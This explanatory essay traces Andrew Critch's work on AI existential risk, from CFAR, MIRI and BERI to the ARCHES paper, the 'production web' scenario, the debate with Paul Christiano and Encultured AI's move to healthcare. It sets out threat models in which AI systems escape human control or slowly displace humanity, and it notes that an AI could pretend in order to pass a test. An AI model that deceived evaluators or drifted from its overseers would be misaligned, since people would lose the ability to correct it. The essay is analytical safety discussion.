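# Andrew Critch's changing strategy on AI risk, from the Center for Applied Rationality to Encultured AI

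## How did Critch come to work on AI risk, and why did they change institutions so often before 2018?

Andrew Critch is a mathematician from Newfoundland, Canada, who works on reducing the risk that artificial intelligence will wipe out humanity. They have pursued that aim through teaching, stock trading, research, philanthropy and, most recently, business. Their main posts, mostly as Critch dates them on their own website, are:

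- 2008–2013: doctoral student in mathematics, University of California, Berkeley
- 2011–2014: co-founder and curriculum developer, Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR)
- 2014–2015: algorithmic stock trader, Jane Street Capital, New York
- 2015–2017: research fellow, Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)
- 2017: founder, Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI)
- 2017 to the present: research scientist, Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at UC Berkeley, full-time until 2021 and about one day a week since 2022
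- 2021 to the present: co-founder and chief executive, Encultured AI

In an October 2024 essay, *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch gave an explanation that connects the early part of this list. They wrote that they began in 2012 by trying to "build and finance a community of awareness" about the problem of controlling AI, then did research at MIRI in 2015 and 2016. This suggests that CFAR was for building the community, Jane Street for financing it and MIRI for research. But Critch wrote this about a decade later, and documents from the time support only parts of it.

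### The risk in question

A Cambridge research centre, quoted in Idealist's *The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, defines an existential risk as one that "threatens the existence of our entire species". Many writers also include catastrophes that some people would survive but from which humanity could never recover. Critch often shortens the term to "x-risk" and calls the work of preventing it "x-safety".

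In AI, the worry is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. AGI has no agreed definition, so forecasts of when it will arrive depend on which definition the forecaster uses. One possible bad outcome is a loss of control, an event after which humans can no longer stop or correct the system.

Critch further divides the dangers by how many actors it takes to produce them. Unipolar risk comes from one dominant AI system that escapes control and imposes its goals on everyone. Multipolar risk comes from many AI systems and institutions interacting. Even if every system obeys its owner, competition between the owners could drive pollution, resource depletion or war to the point where people cannot survive. Critch started with the problem of control and turned towards multipolar risk around the time they worked at MIRI.

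### Andrew Ng's visit and the founding of CFAR

Critch traces their concern to 2010, when Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher at Stanford University, visited Berkeley and convinced them that AGI would arrive within their lifetimes. They describe this in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), an online essay about AI companies and AI policy. Critch had moved to Rome as a visiting scholar in January 2010 and returned to Berkeley in August, so Ng's visit was probably in the last months of the year.

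Critch credits Ng with a belief about timing, but does not write that Ng thought AGI was dangerous. Ng later became known for the opposite opinion, comparing such fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In the 2023 essay, Critch does not explain how they got from "in our lifetimes" to "it may kill us all."

In autumn 2011 Critch moved from pure algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations, to algebraic statistics, which applies the same tools to statistical models. Their thesis work dealt with causal inference and machine learning. Critch writes on their website that they switched because machine learning had become "so incredibly cool" that they could not stop thinking about it, and does not mention risk as a reason.

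Critch co-founded CFAR, a Berkeley nonprofit that runs workshops on making and carrying out decisions, between 2011 and 2012, while still a doctoral student. Its teachers drew their techniques from cognitive science and from data on earlier workshops. Critch finished the doctorate in May 2013, and that September they took leave from a research fellowship at the Mathematical Biosciences Institute in Columbus, Ohio, to build and expand CFAR. They were stepping away from an academic career that was going well. According to the biography published by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaking body that Critch later set up, universities had offered them faculty and research positions in mathematics, mathematical biosciences and philosophy.

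Critch has given two reasons for working at CFAR. In the 2023 essay, they list it first among the things they did to reduce existential risk, which they call their primary professional ambition of the previous twelve years or so. In an undated passage on their website, they recommend CFAR as the best education per dollar they have seen anywhere. The passage is apparently an early one, since it describes CFAR in the present tense as having seven full-time employees. Read alone, it suggests that Critch's motive was to improve education. The two motives are compatible, and a short biography may leave out its subject's larger worries. Still, the evidence linking CFAR to AI risk comes from what Critch wrote afterwards.

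### Jane Street and MIRI

In April 2014 Critch moved to New York to trade stocks by algorithm at Jane Street Capital. In the 2023 essay they called this "earning to give", the effective altruism movement's term for taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. The remark about "financing" a community is from the 2024 essay. Critch doesn't say in either essay how much they gave or to whom, and the website lists only the job title and dates.

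They stayed less than a year and a half. On 31 August 2015, the last day of a fundraising drive, MIRI's *Final fundraiser day* (2015) announced that Critch would start there the next morning. MIRI is a Berkeley nonprofit that did mathematical research on how to make very capable AI systems safe. Its core research team had three fellows at the start of that summer and added a fourth in August. MIRI's *September 2015 Newsletter* (2015) counted Critch as the fifth. The same newsletter reported that the drive, MIRI's largest until then, had raised $629,123 from 258 donors.

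When MIRI announced the hire, it praised Critch's ability as a mathematician and their knack for explaining complex ideas. It also expected their enthusiasm to help interest the wider AI community in its research. Critch's own reasons are harder to find. Neither their website nor the 2023 essay explains why they left Jane Street, and MIRI's announcement covers only what MIRI hoped to gain.

At MIRI, Critch worked on bounded computational reasoning (how an agent with limited computing time should reason) and open-source game theory (how agents behave when they can read one another's source code). They left in 2017, and the website again lists dates without a reason. The 2024 essay comes closest to explaining the move. In it, Critch recalls concluding, around 2015 and 2016, that multipolar risks, being harder to pin down, would be even more neglected than unipolar ones. Critch doesn't quite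 say that this was why they left, and they had already taken up open-source game theory while at MIRI, so the new interest did not by itself require a new employer.

### BERI and CHAI

In 2017, Critch became what they call "full-time employee #1" at CHAI, a Berkeley research centre led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that studies how to keep advanced AI systems under human control and in line with human values. That year they also founded BERI, a charity that does odd jobs for researchers. BERI (2017) told the funder Open Philanthropy in its application that Critch, its volunteer executive director, wanted to spend at most one day a week on it because they were already a full-time AI safety researcher.

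Critch's reasons for starting BERI, unlike those for working at Jane Street, survive in documents from the time. The grant report, Long-Term Future Fund's *March 2017* (2017), records the argument that a body independent of any university could help several organisations at once and move faster than a university would. Critch asked for $50,000 to get started. The fund gave $14,838, all the money it had, and its manager found the rest elsewhere.

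A university can hire a web developer or an events organiser, but only slowly, under rules about what each pot of money may buy, and usually through staff who work office hours. According to BERI's proposal to Open Philanthropy, CHAI arranged its first conference at short notice and outside working hours. Berkeley's administrators could not help with the setup, so BERI hired an event coordinator. BERI also lent CHAI a contractor for its website, who usually made changes the same day. This freed time for Smitha Milli, a student who had been maintaining the site alongside her research.

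According to the proposal, academics advance by writing papers, so work such as reproducing published results or cleaning up software for release does nothing for a young academic's career, even though a research group needs it. A contractor headed for industry can list that work as an accomplishment. BERI could also try people out on small projects, typically for two months, before committing to them.

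BERI asked for $162,490 to run itself for eighteen months and $241,400 for contractors to work with CHAI. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2017) lists an award of $403,890 in July 2017, which is the total of the two requests. The award did not include a further $245,810 that BERI had described as a stretch goal.

In January 2022 BERI surveyed 58 people across its 14 university collaborations about whether its help had made a difference, and received 28 anonymous replies. Respondents estimated that 35% of the projects BERI had assisted would not have happened otherwise, and that another 54% would have happened more slowly or taken them more effort. Almost nobody reported that BERI had made things worse. These figures are guesses by people who were getting a free service, about half of those asked did not answer, and BERI had deliberately favoured people it had helped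 recently when choosing whom to survey. Even after a generous discount for these biases, 35% is high for a charity that typically helps with administrative tasks such as paying invoices on time. BERI has since grown without Critch running it day to day. Sawyer Bernath has run it since 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, and BERI counted 37 university collaborations when it set out its goals for 2024.

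In 2017 Critch wrote publicly about what such an organisation owes to outsiders. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* quotes a blog post from May in which they wrote that their work had "fairly broad-sweeping consequences" and that they wanted to deserve the trust society had implicitly placed in them. BERI had money to give away by October, when Critch took up the idea again in a post about ethics and growth on BERI's own blog.

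### From BERI's grants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund

BERI announced its first grants in September 2017, giving $100,000 each to MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with existential risk. In December Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, donated about $5 million to the programme. The next month BERI gave CFAR $800,000 towards a permanent venue. Critch was helping to direct money to two former employers, MIRI and CFAR, within a year of leaving MIRI.

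Grantmaking on this scale was an odd fit for a charity built to supply contractors, and BERI handed it off. The Survival and Flourishing Fund began in 2019 with about $2 million from BERI, which had come from Tallinn. Critch established the fund with Tallinn's support and now advises it for about two hours a week. Its organisers call it a virtual fund, meaning that it collects and evaluates applications and donors then decide what to pay. In 2019 it recommended roughly $1.8 million in total over two rounds. The main round of 2026, with Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz as funders, came to $63.64 million.

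Critch also co-developed the S-Process (the S stands for "simulation"), the fund's method for making decisions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) sets out the main steps. Evaluators, called recommenders, give each applicant a marginal utility function, a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do given how many dollars the applicant already has. They discuss the applications and revise their curves. Meanwhile, the funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much the funder values letting each one allocate the next dollar. Software combines the curves into proposed grants, which the funder can then adjust.

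In a 2021 round, the software had the recommenders take turns, each assigning $1,000 at a time to the applicant for whom the next dollar was worth most on that recommender's own curves. Suppose a recommender has $100,000 to direct and two applicants. The first dollar to applicant A is worth 10 units of good and the first dollar to B is worth 5. For each applicant, the value of a further dollar falls in a straight line, reaching zero when that applicant has received $100,000. The first $50,000 all goes to A. A's next dollar is then worth 5, the same as B's first, so B receives two dollars for every further dollar to A. A finishes with about $67,000 and B with about $33,000.

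If A persuades the recommender that it could usefully spend $200,000, its curve falls half as fast. Its hundred-thousandth dollar is then still worth 5, and A receives the entire sum. Applicants can therefore get more money by saying they could use more, unless the recommender doubts the claim and redraws the curve.

Recommenders don't vote in this procedure, so one who strongly favors an organization can be enough to get it a recommendation. In 2025 the fund divided its twelve recommenders into a main track and two others, focused on fairness and freedom. It recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI, of which $1,561,000 came from the freedom track, $46,000 from the main track and nothing from the fairness track. As a partial counterweight, the fund added a simulated thirteenth recommender, whose curves are the average of the others'. None of MIRI's recommendation came from this simulated recommender,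 but $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR AI did. FAR AI is a safety research nonprofit that none of the three tracks had backed heavily.

The fund has also supported Critch's own research. In the first half of 2021, it recommended that Tallinn give UC Berkeley $898,000 for Critch's work at CHAI. The grant was one of the five largest in that round.

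## Why did Critch come to see many interacting AI systems as the greater danger?

When Critch first turned to multipolar risk, they expected other people to neglect it because it is "harder to operationalize" (*My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*). A researcher studying one machine with one owner can at least write down what the owner wants and check whether the machine does it, but when there are fifty companies and their machines, it isn't obvious whose wishes count or which machine to blame when things go wrong.

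That argument is about neglect, and people sometimes neglect a danger because it is small. Critch later claimed that multipolar risk was also the larger danger. In an interview about a paper they published in 2020, Critch named externalities (costs that fall on outsiders, such as pollution) as the most likely source of existential risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's podcast notes. Critch worried that many AI systems and their owners would compete in ways that harmed everyone, and that no company would have a commercial reason to prevent it. In 2021, Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would give up control of their technology until humanity died out, and at most about a 3% chance that a single system would take over the world.

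### Two programs that read each other's code

Critch's first technical work on interacting systems used the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other player does, a player gets one more point by defecting, so the standard prediction is that both defect.

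*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) studies a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the players are programs that can read each other's source code. One of them, FairBot, searches for a proof, at most *k* characters long, that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough. This is counterintuitive because each program cooperates only after proving that the other will, and neither has an instruction to go first, so both searches seem bound to fail. Critch had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try to predict the outcome, and all of them got it wrong at first, as did Critch.

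The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy. Anyone who reads the code can prove the "if" statement, because a short enough proof of P would make FairBot cooperate. Löb's theorem then supplies the proof of P itself. It does so with a specially constructed sentence S, which is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P is true":

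1. Suppose S is provable. A computer can check the proof, so the system can also prove that S is provable. Combining that with S gives a proof of P.
2. By FairBot's code, if P is provable, then P is true.
3. So if S is provable, P is true. But that is S itself, so these steps have proved S.
4. S is therefore provable, and P follows.

The ordinary theorem ignores the length of proofs, but length matters when a program searches only proofs of up to *k* characters. Critch proved a version that limits proof length. A single argument covers every *k* above some threshold, and applying it to a particular *k* adds little more than the characters needed to write that number, so the proof is short enough for the program to find.

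A program that always defects gains nothing from this. FairBot cooperates only when it has a proof that its opponent will, and a sound proof system cannot prove anything false. FairBot therefore finds no proof and defects, and each side gets 1 point. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, use the same reasoning to show that no opponent can defect against such a program while it cooperates. FairBot is also less fragile than an earlier program that cooperated only with exact copies of itself, and so would defect if somebody added a comment to its opponent's code.

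Under the reverse rule, a program cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two such programs defect against each other if they search long enough for a proof, even though this rule sounds more generous. The same argument applies, with "defect" in place of "cooperate".

Companies and governments differ greatly from the programs in this setting. Each program gets a true and complete copy of the other, whereas a company's bylaws don't determine what it will do next year, and its managers can conceal their plans. Even for software, the search described by Critch and colleagues is impractical for proofs of any useful length, because it runs through every string of characters in alphabetical order. They expect the results to hold for more efficient searches, and conjecture that a form better suited to human institutions may exist. The theorem also doesn't protect third parties,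 since two programs could cooperate at the expense of people who aren't in the game.

### ARCHES

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Critch and David Krueger, then a machine learning researcher at the Université de Montréal, tried to describe the danger without assuming that AI must first reach human level. They call an AI system prepotent if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and people could not stop or reverse the change even if they all agreed to try.

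A prepotent system need not be an AGI. A virus can kill a far more intelligent animal by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond, and a machine that multiplied quickly enough could overwhelm civilisation in the same way. A system could also become prepotent by outdoing the world's scientists and engineers, or by persuading nations to hand over their resources.

Critch and Krueger think prepotent AI would probably cause human extinction, though prepotence doesn't imply this by definition. Machines can already operate on Mars, but humans need a narrow range of temperatures, air, water and food, and most large changes to the planet would take it outside that range. The argument is strongest for a system built with no regard for human survival. Real builders would presumably make some effort to protect people, and Critch and Krueger leave open how much would be enough.

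They then classify situations by how many people delegate a task and how many AI systems carry it out. A well-organised institution can count as one person.

- **Single/single:** one person instructs one system, such as a personal assistant.
- **Single/multi:** one company runs a fleet of systems.
- **Multi/single:** several governments share control of one system.
- **Multi/multi:** rival companies or countries each run their own.

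Most technical safety research had dealt with the single/single case, in which one AI system serves one person or organization. Critch and Krueger expect that case to be short-lived for any powerful system, because outsiders will demand a share of control, the owners will sell copies and competitors will imitate it. Better methods for making one system obey one person also encourage people to deploy such systems, so the world could fill with obedient systems before anyone understands how they interact. In the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, for example, competing firms' trading algorithms produced a sudden fall in prices that none of the firms had planned.

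ARCHES describes five direct routes to a fatal deployment. There may be no single team in charge of the technology. If there is a team, it may not recognise that the technology is prepotent, or it may not recognise that humans could not survive it. Somebody may release the technology against the team's wishes, or the team may release it on purpose, out of malice, indifference or confusion. ARCHES also describes four social conditions that make these routes more likely: development races, economic displacement, human enfeeblement and a breakdown in discussion of the risk.

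Economic displacement here means more than unemployment. Automated corporations could spread from finance and manufacturing into mining and forestry, until together they could sustain and expand an economy without people. Humans would then have nothing the corporations needed, and so no leverage over their pollution or use of resources. The machine economy as a whole would be prepotent, even though nobody had set out to build it. Enfeeblement is slower and less direct. If machines take over most physical and mental work, people may grow weaker and less able to manage the dangerous technologies they have inherited. Critch and Krueger suggest monitoring this through measures such as literacy, numeracy and attention span.

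The rest of the paper covers 29 research directions. For each one, Critch and Krueger typically describe an analogy from human society, a scenario in which the research could prevent extinction, existing work to build on, and possible side effects. Where relevant, they also explain how the direction would help the others.

The first direction is transparency, the ability to inspect how an AI system reaches its decisions, much as tax authorities can examine the records that businesses must keep. Developers who could see inside a system might notice before deployment that it was prepotent or dangerous, and could inspect any AI guarding their computers against theft. Researchers already had tools for visualising neural networks and for finding which features of an input most affected a decision. Some had trained systems to explain themselves in ordinary language, but the explanations did not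 always match how the system had reached its answer. Critch and Krueger warn that training a system to give convincing explanations would amount to training it to deceive people whenever it was wrong. Transparency tools could also do harm if they helped engineers build more complex systems and then failed on the most powerful ones.

### Critch's ratings of research areas

Critch and Krueger did not rank the directions. Five months later, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) gave each of ten established fields a score out of ten for its helpfulness in preventing an existential catastrophe, calling the scores "entirely subjective". Critch said that about half of their motivation for writing it was concern that progress on single/single alignment (getting one AI system to do what one person or institution wants) would not be enough.

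Interpretability (which is close to transparency) and accountability in machine learning scored highest, at 8. Critch's general argument for such work is political. Governments find it hard to require something that companies can plausibly call impossible, and that excuse is weaker if researchers have already published a way of doing it. Computational social choice, the study of combining many people's preferences by algorithm, scored 7. This is a little odd, since Critch describes the future political demand it would meet as even more important than the present demand for interpretability.

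Two fields scored 1. One was robustness to unfamiliar conditions. Companies need it anyway to sell products, and Critch thought the field paid too little attention to how systems interact. The other was preference learning, in which a system works out what a person wants. This is a single/single problem, and Critch expected it to no longer be neglected by 2030.

Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several AI systems together by trial and error, a score of 2, even though the field deals with interacting systems. Critch expected companies to use it mainly to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines, and feared that machines that learned to cooperate with each other might exclude humans.

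Agent foundations, the field nearest to Critch's own work on FairBot, scored only 3 for helpfulness but 8 for educational value. Critch illustrated the field's use with a calculation. Suppose AI systems perform some operation a million times, and each operation could cause a catastrophe. To be even 55% sure of avoiding one, people need each operation to be about 99.99994% safe, so a safety level that sounds excellent for one system can be far too low for a society of them.

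### The production web

The paper and the ratings had little in the way of a story. Critch supplied several in March 2021. The main one, in Critch (2021), *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, runs as follows:

1. Researchers publish a new algorithm, and competing companies turn it into software that can do most of a manager's job.
2. Firms that don't adopt the software fall behind, so nearly all of them do.
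3. The most automated firms, in sectors such as materials, construction and utilities, trade more and more with one another. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from firms outside it.
4. Software and robots replace almost all the web's human workers, who leave with generous payments.
5. The firms find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the paper trail. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so nobody can show in court that consumers have suffered harm.
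6. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone realises that the firms' goals are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the firms too heavily to shut them down.
7. The firms gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which humans need and machines don't.

In a second version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In a third, the banks automate and keep up, and countries with strict rules relax them to avoid losing business. Both versions end the same way as the first. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. They compare it to a group walking to a restaurant. The people at the front may change places, and someone who wanders off will usually come back, but the group still gets there. Similarly,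 fixing one company's AI would probably not change the outcome. Critch therefore wanted researchers to look for ways to ease the competition as well as ways to make each system safe.

A later reviewer admired the post but questioned how robust the process is, objecting that Critch assumes firms nearly always make the most efficient change available. Real companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers can revolt.

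### Christiano's objections

The most probing criticism came in the comments from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Critch maintained that the story could happen even if each company's AI followed its owners' instructions well, but Christiano thought it described ordinary misalignment. He questioned why a company would maximise production if its AI were working for the shareholders. He argued that an obedient automated chief executive would warn the board about what was coming and, if food and oxygen were running out, would put as much effort into securing them as into building factories.

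Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. Multiplying one by itself a million times still gives one, but doing the same with 0.9999 gives practically zero. The comparison assumes that small errors compound and that nobody corrects them. Critch also described how the correction might stop. At first the automated executive meets regularly with the board to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to hold fewer of them. The executive warns that its decisions will drift from the board's wishes, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would like the others to stop cutting back on meetings, but they fail to agree.

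This is a better story than the one in the post because obedience itself leads to the loss of control. Christiano still called such a system misaligned. He argued that alignment research is supposed to prevent an AI from keeping its owner satisfied day to day while drifting away from what the owner really wants.

Their disagreement was partly about the meaning of a word, but Christiano also doubted that competition would be strong enough to cause the harm Critch feared. He estimated that if most people saved 99% of their income and someone who spent more on human needs saved 95%, that person's share of the world's wealth would fall by only about half while the economy grew ten-thousandfold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the saving rate, the loss is closer to a third, which helps his case. Critch accepted that supporting humans would be cheap in the long run, but thought that ruthless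 groups could gain an early lead, in steps too small to alarm a regulator, and that their rivals would then copy them.

Christiano asked why the ruthless groups would be better at gaining influence. Critch answered that the parts of each society devoted to production would cooperate with one another more easily than the societies themselves could, since "make more" is a simpler goal to agree on than "protect what people value". Christiano asked for an example and pointed out that American manufacturers who gave their methods to Chinese ones would lose money and so be less likely to survive. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less, and proposed to address the confusion in a new post. Christiano's argument was stronger, because Critch never identified a form of cooperation that competition would clearly reward.

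Another commenter, Carl Shulman, argued that the United States, China and a few allies were powerful enough to stop the process, and that honest AI advisers would warn their leaders that it was going to kill them. Critch doubted that governments would notice in time.

By the end, Critch and Christiano agreed that alignment and cooperation were both worth working on, but they still disagreed about where an additional researcher would do more good. Critch expected companies to pay for alignment because their products needed it, leaving cooperation short of researchers. Christiano saw a tension here, because in Critch's own story companies adopt less reliably aligned systems to gain an advantage. Critch answered that companies would make AI reliable enough to serve their own interests, but that this standard could be far too low for humanity as a whole. Neither had data on how companies would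 behave, and they left the disagreement unresolved.

### TASRA and *Gradual Disempowerment*

In June 2023 Critch posted *TASRA: A Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI*, written with Stuart Russell. ARCHES had started from what an AI system could do to the planet, whereas TASRA sorts risks by who is accountable: whether anyone in particular created the technology, whether its makers foresaw the harm and whether anyone intended it. The production web belongs in the first of its six categories, "diffusion of responsibility", in which no single creator is to blame. TASRA also has separate categories for weapons made by criminals and by states, and covers harms to society short of extinction.

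*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues including Krueger, extends the argument from the economy to culture and the state. Governments have had to listen to their citizens to some extent because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work and generates the tax revenue, governments will need their citizens less, and voting may not be enough to keep them responsive. This partly answers Christiano's question about how shareholders could lose out while their machines remained obedient. Shareholders rely on a state to enforce their property rights, and the state might no longer have much reason to listen to them.

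Critch is not among the authors. Krueger worked on both papers, which is a direct link to ARCHES, but Critch was not the only source for the idea. In the 2021 post, Critch credited the blogger Scott Alexander, who had written about it in 2016, with the term "ascended economy" for a network of companies that runs without humans and gradually comes to disregard their values.

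## Why did Critch start a company, and why did it move from video games to healthcare?

Critch co-founded Encultured AI in 2021, the year they published the production web story. According to their website, they began working there full-time in spring 2022. The other co-founders are Nick Hay and Jaan Tallinn. Hay had co-written a paper arguing that people who design AI should learn from the emotions that mammals have in common, and Tallinn's donations had paid for much of Critch's earlier grantmaking. Critch and Hay introduced the company publicly in three posts in August 2022. *Encultured AI (org)*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes it as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

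### A video game as a testing ground

Encultured AI first planned to build a platform where researchers inside and outside the company could test AI systems with real people. Some of the topics it wanted the platform to cover, such as interpretability, had already begun to attract researchers worried about extinction. Two others, how an AI system could look after living things and how it could learn a human culture, had attracted almost none.

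Living things are harder to help than the idealized decision-makers in most theoretical work. Their bodies are soft, and they can have problems in their cells, minds, relationships or communities, so a good helper has to attend to several levels at once. They are also imperfect, so a machine that treats a person as the ideal solution to some simple problem will misunderstand that person.

Critch and Hay particularly emphasized boundaries, a term they used for anything from a cell membrane to a house, a national border or a taboo. They thought researchers trying to stop an AI from causing side effects often really want it to respect boundaries. They cited the biologist Michael Levin, who found that opening and closing the channels between neighbouring cells can make genetically cancerous cells behave normally, or make healthy cells form tumours, without changing their genes. Critch and Hay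 believed that some principles of this kind are simple enough to hold across species and scales. But cells are very different from countries, and Critch and Hay offered their other examples, anecdotes about people who had learned to live alongside lions and bees, only as illustrations.

Encultured AI's engineering began with a physics engine, software that would let people and artificial agents interact in a virtual world. The company also needed many people to take part. It first thought of paying them, then decided to offer a service they would want to use anyway. It compared six kinds of service by asking whether the company could follow the market and still pursue its aims, whether the service would yield good data, whether progress in it would alarm rival countries, and whether it would allow tests in which AI helps a being with a body.

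Education did badly because the parents and governments who pay for it don't use it, and because one country might see another's teaching software as a propaganda machine. Agriculture is unthreatening but offered no good way to involve many users. Social media had many users but did not involve bodies. Healthcare "came close to being our top choice" but fell short because privacy laws make medical data hard to obtain. Video games did well on every criterion, as long as simulated bodies were good enough.

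Encultured AI planned to test experimental AI systems by letting them act among the game's players. If a system wrecked things the players had built, or changed the game's culture in ways they disliked, the company would conclude that the system probably shouldn't act on its own in the real world. Eventually the company hoped to challenge the leading AI developers to produce systems whose play humans would endorse. It promised to keep characters capable of suffering out of the game, and to allow violence only alongside rewards for avoiding it. Critch and Hay did not expect the game to save the world by itself, and wrote that they didn't want as much control as that would take.

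The outside summary *What is Encultured's research agenda?* connects the plan to Critch's worry about races between AI developers. Each developer might prefer to spend longer on safety checks but skip them for fear that a rival will deploy first. A ready-made test could make checking quicker, although developers would still have a reason to hurry.

Several readers of the announcement had doubts. One pointed out that an AI of roughly human intelligence would realise it was in a game, since ordinary players would not try to hide this. Its behaviour in the game might then reveal little about how it would behave elsewhere. This is a serious problem for any test that a system can pass by pretending. But Encultured had claimed only that a bad result would be a reason to hold a system back, which is true even if a good result proves nothing.

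Another reader, an amateur game designer, complained that the company had said a great deal about AI without saying what players would do. They gave about an 80% chance that the founders would find the work shockingly hard and give up within a year, and suggested building AI for existing studios instead. The designer admitted they had never finished even a small prototype, and had missed that the company's website listed a game developer. But a second designer, who had spent years on games that mix competition with cooperation, also thought the company was underestimating the work.

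### The turn to healthcare

Encultured had publicly changed course by about July 2024, when Sailor Sega Saturn, a pseudonymous forum commenter, quoted the company's blog to ridicule it. The company explained there that it had gone into gaming to learn how people and AI interact, and had come to see healthcare as "a likely next step for us after gaming". It did little to publicize the change. At the end of December, the LessWrong entry on Encultured still listed the platform for experiments as its main strategy.

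The blog makes the move sound planned, and the 2022 comparison partly supports this, since healthcare nearly won. Neither explains why the company left games when it did. Two years after the announcement, a reader asked Critch for a postmortem, and whether another team should take over the idea or even the prototypes. Nobody replied in the thread. Critch's long essay of October 2024 mentions the game in only half a sentence, as a way of studying multipolar risk in virtual worlds "tailored to include caretaking relationships". The 2022 posts confirm the part about caretaking.

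Privacy laws were still a nuisance in 2024, but a shortage of data mattered much less to the company by then. In 2022, the service was meant to provide people and data for experiments. By 2024, Critch wanted a healthcare business to succeed for its own sake, and the company's product did not train AI on patients' sensitive records.

Encultured kept some of its original research interest. On its blog, it said its long-term goal was "artificial general healthcare", technology that could repair damage in cells, organs, people and perhaps groups of people. It reasoned that an autoimmune disorder, in which the body attacks itself, may be mathematically similar to a society in conflict. Sailor Sega Saturn took this as proof that the founders knew nothing about medicine and were after American healthcare money. This criticism was more insult than argument, but Encultured had not shown that the similarity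 was close enough to be useful to doctors.

### An economy that needs people

Critch set out the reasoning behind the new business in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose engineers make AI systems that reliably obey their owners. The owners still decide what to ask for.
2. Some owners will accept that machines are going to replace humanity and that humans will die out. Critch calls this attitude successionism.
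3. With such people's help, the machine economy grows. This consists of the industries needed to build and maintain machines, such as mining, construction, manufacturing and freight. The human economy, which serves people but not machines, shrinks. It includes healthcare, agriculture, education and entertainment.
4. Eventually the economy neither needs nor serves humans, and they die out. Critch calls this process industrial dehumanization.
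5. Companies in the human economy have a commercial interest in keeping people alive and well. If they profit enough from AI in its early years, they may be strong enough to resist.
6. Healthcare is the best of these industries to strengthen.

Much of this comes from the production web, with the addition of people who let it happen. In 2021 Critch had blamed competition that nobody could stop, but now they expected 1% to 10% of humanity to go along with the process willingly and gain power from it until those people died too.

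Critch had defined successionism as foreseeing human extinction within our lifetimes and accepting it, and listed six attitudes that could lead someone there. Some people hate humanity for what it has done to the environment or to other species. Some would sacrifice it for a transhumanist future, in which technology transforms the human body and mind. Others think of AI as humanity's child, or fall in love with an AI system. Egoists and people fixed on short-term goals may not care what happens afterwards. Critch compared these last two to tobacco companies and oil executives. The comparisons stretch the idea, because an oil executive who ignores global warming need not foresee human extinction within our lifetimes.

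Critch judged that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, would accept human extinction in the service of other goals. The evidence for these numbers is thin. Critch is well placed to hear such views, but the estimate was an impression from conversations with hundreds of colleagues, not the result of a survey. People who say that humanity deserves to be replaced also don't always act on that view.

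To protect the human economy, Critch wanted humanity to achieve "regulatory capture", a term economists normally use as a criticism when an industry gains control of its regulators. In Critch's version, companies that need living customers would lobby on behalf of the human species. Critch also favoured laws requiring human involvement in industry, and social events that leave people glad to be alive. Critch expected successful businesses to push for the laws and pay for the events.

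Critch had several reasons for picking healthcare. It gives people more years of good health, whatever happens with AI. A medical assistant has to look after people while respecting their choices and getting their informed consent, so building one forces engineers to decide what it means for AI to serve humans. The United States and China would probably not be frightened by each other's better hospitals. Critch had made this last point in 2022, when they also claimed that health means something similar for a cell, a family and a country. Critch later came to see the immune system as a model of how a society could defend itself without central control. They also hoped to begin research between 2027 and 2030 on extending human life.

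### Business against charity and policy

Critch addressed the essay mainly to effective altruists and accused them of neglecting business in favour of government and technical work. Critch had kept their distance from the movement for about six years, partly for this reason. Their main example was GPT-4, which OpenAI made available to the public through ChatGPT in 2023. In Critch's view, its release did far more to make policymakers take AGI seriously than all the reports written about AGI, because using a product convinces people more than reading an argument does.

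A business that grows by helping its customers also pays for itself, and customers soon let it know when it has stopped helping. Critch excluded businesses that grow by doing harm, such as illegal arms dealers and social media companies. They thought that useful products made with existing AI would also reduce the temptation to rush towards superintelligence, since people would have fewer problems for it to solve. The GPT-4 example is evidence against this, because ChatGPT was useful to many people and its success brought more money and competitors into the race.

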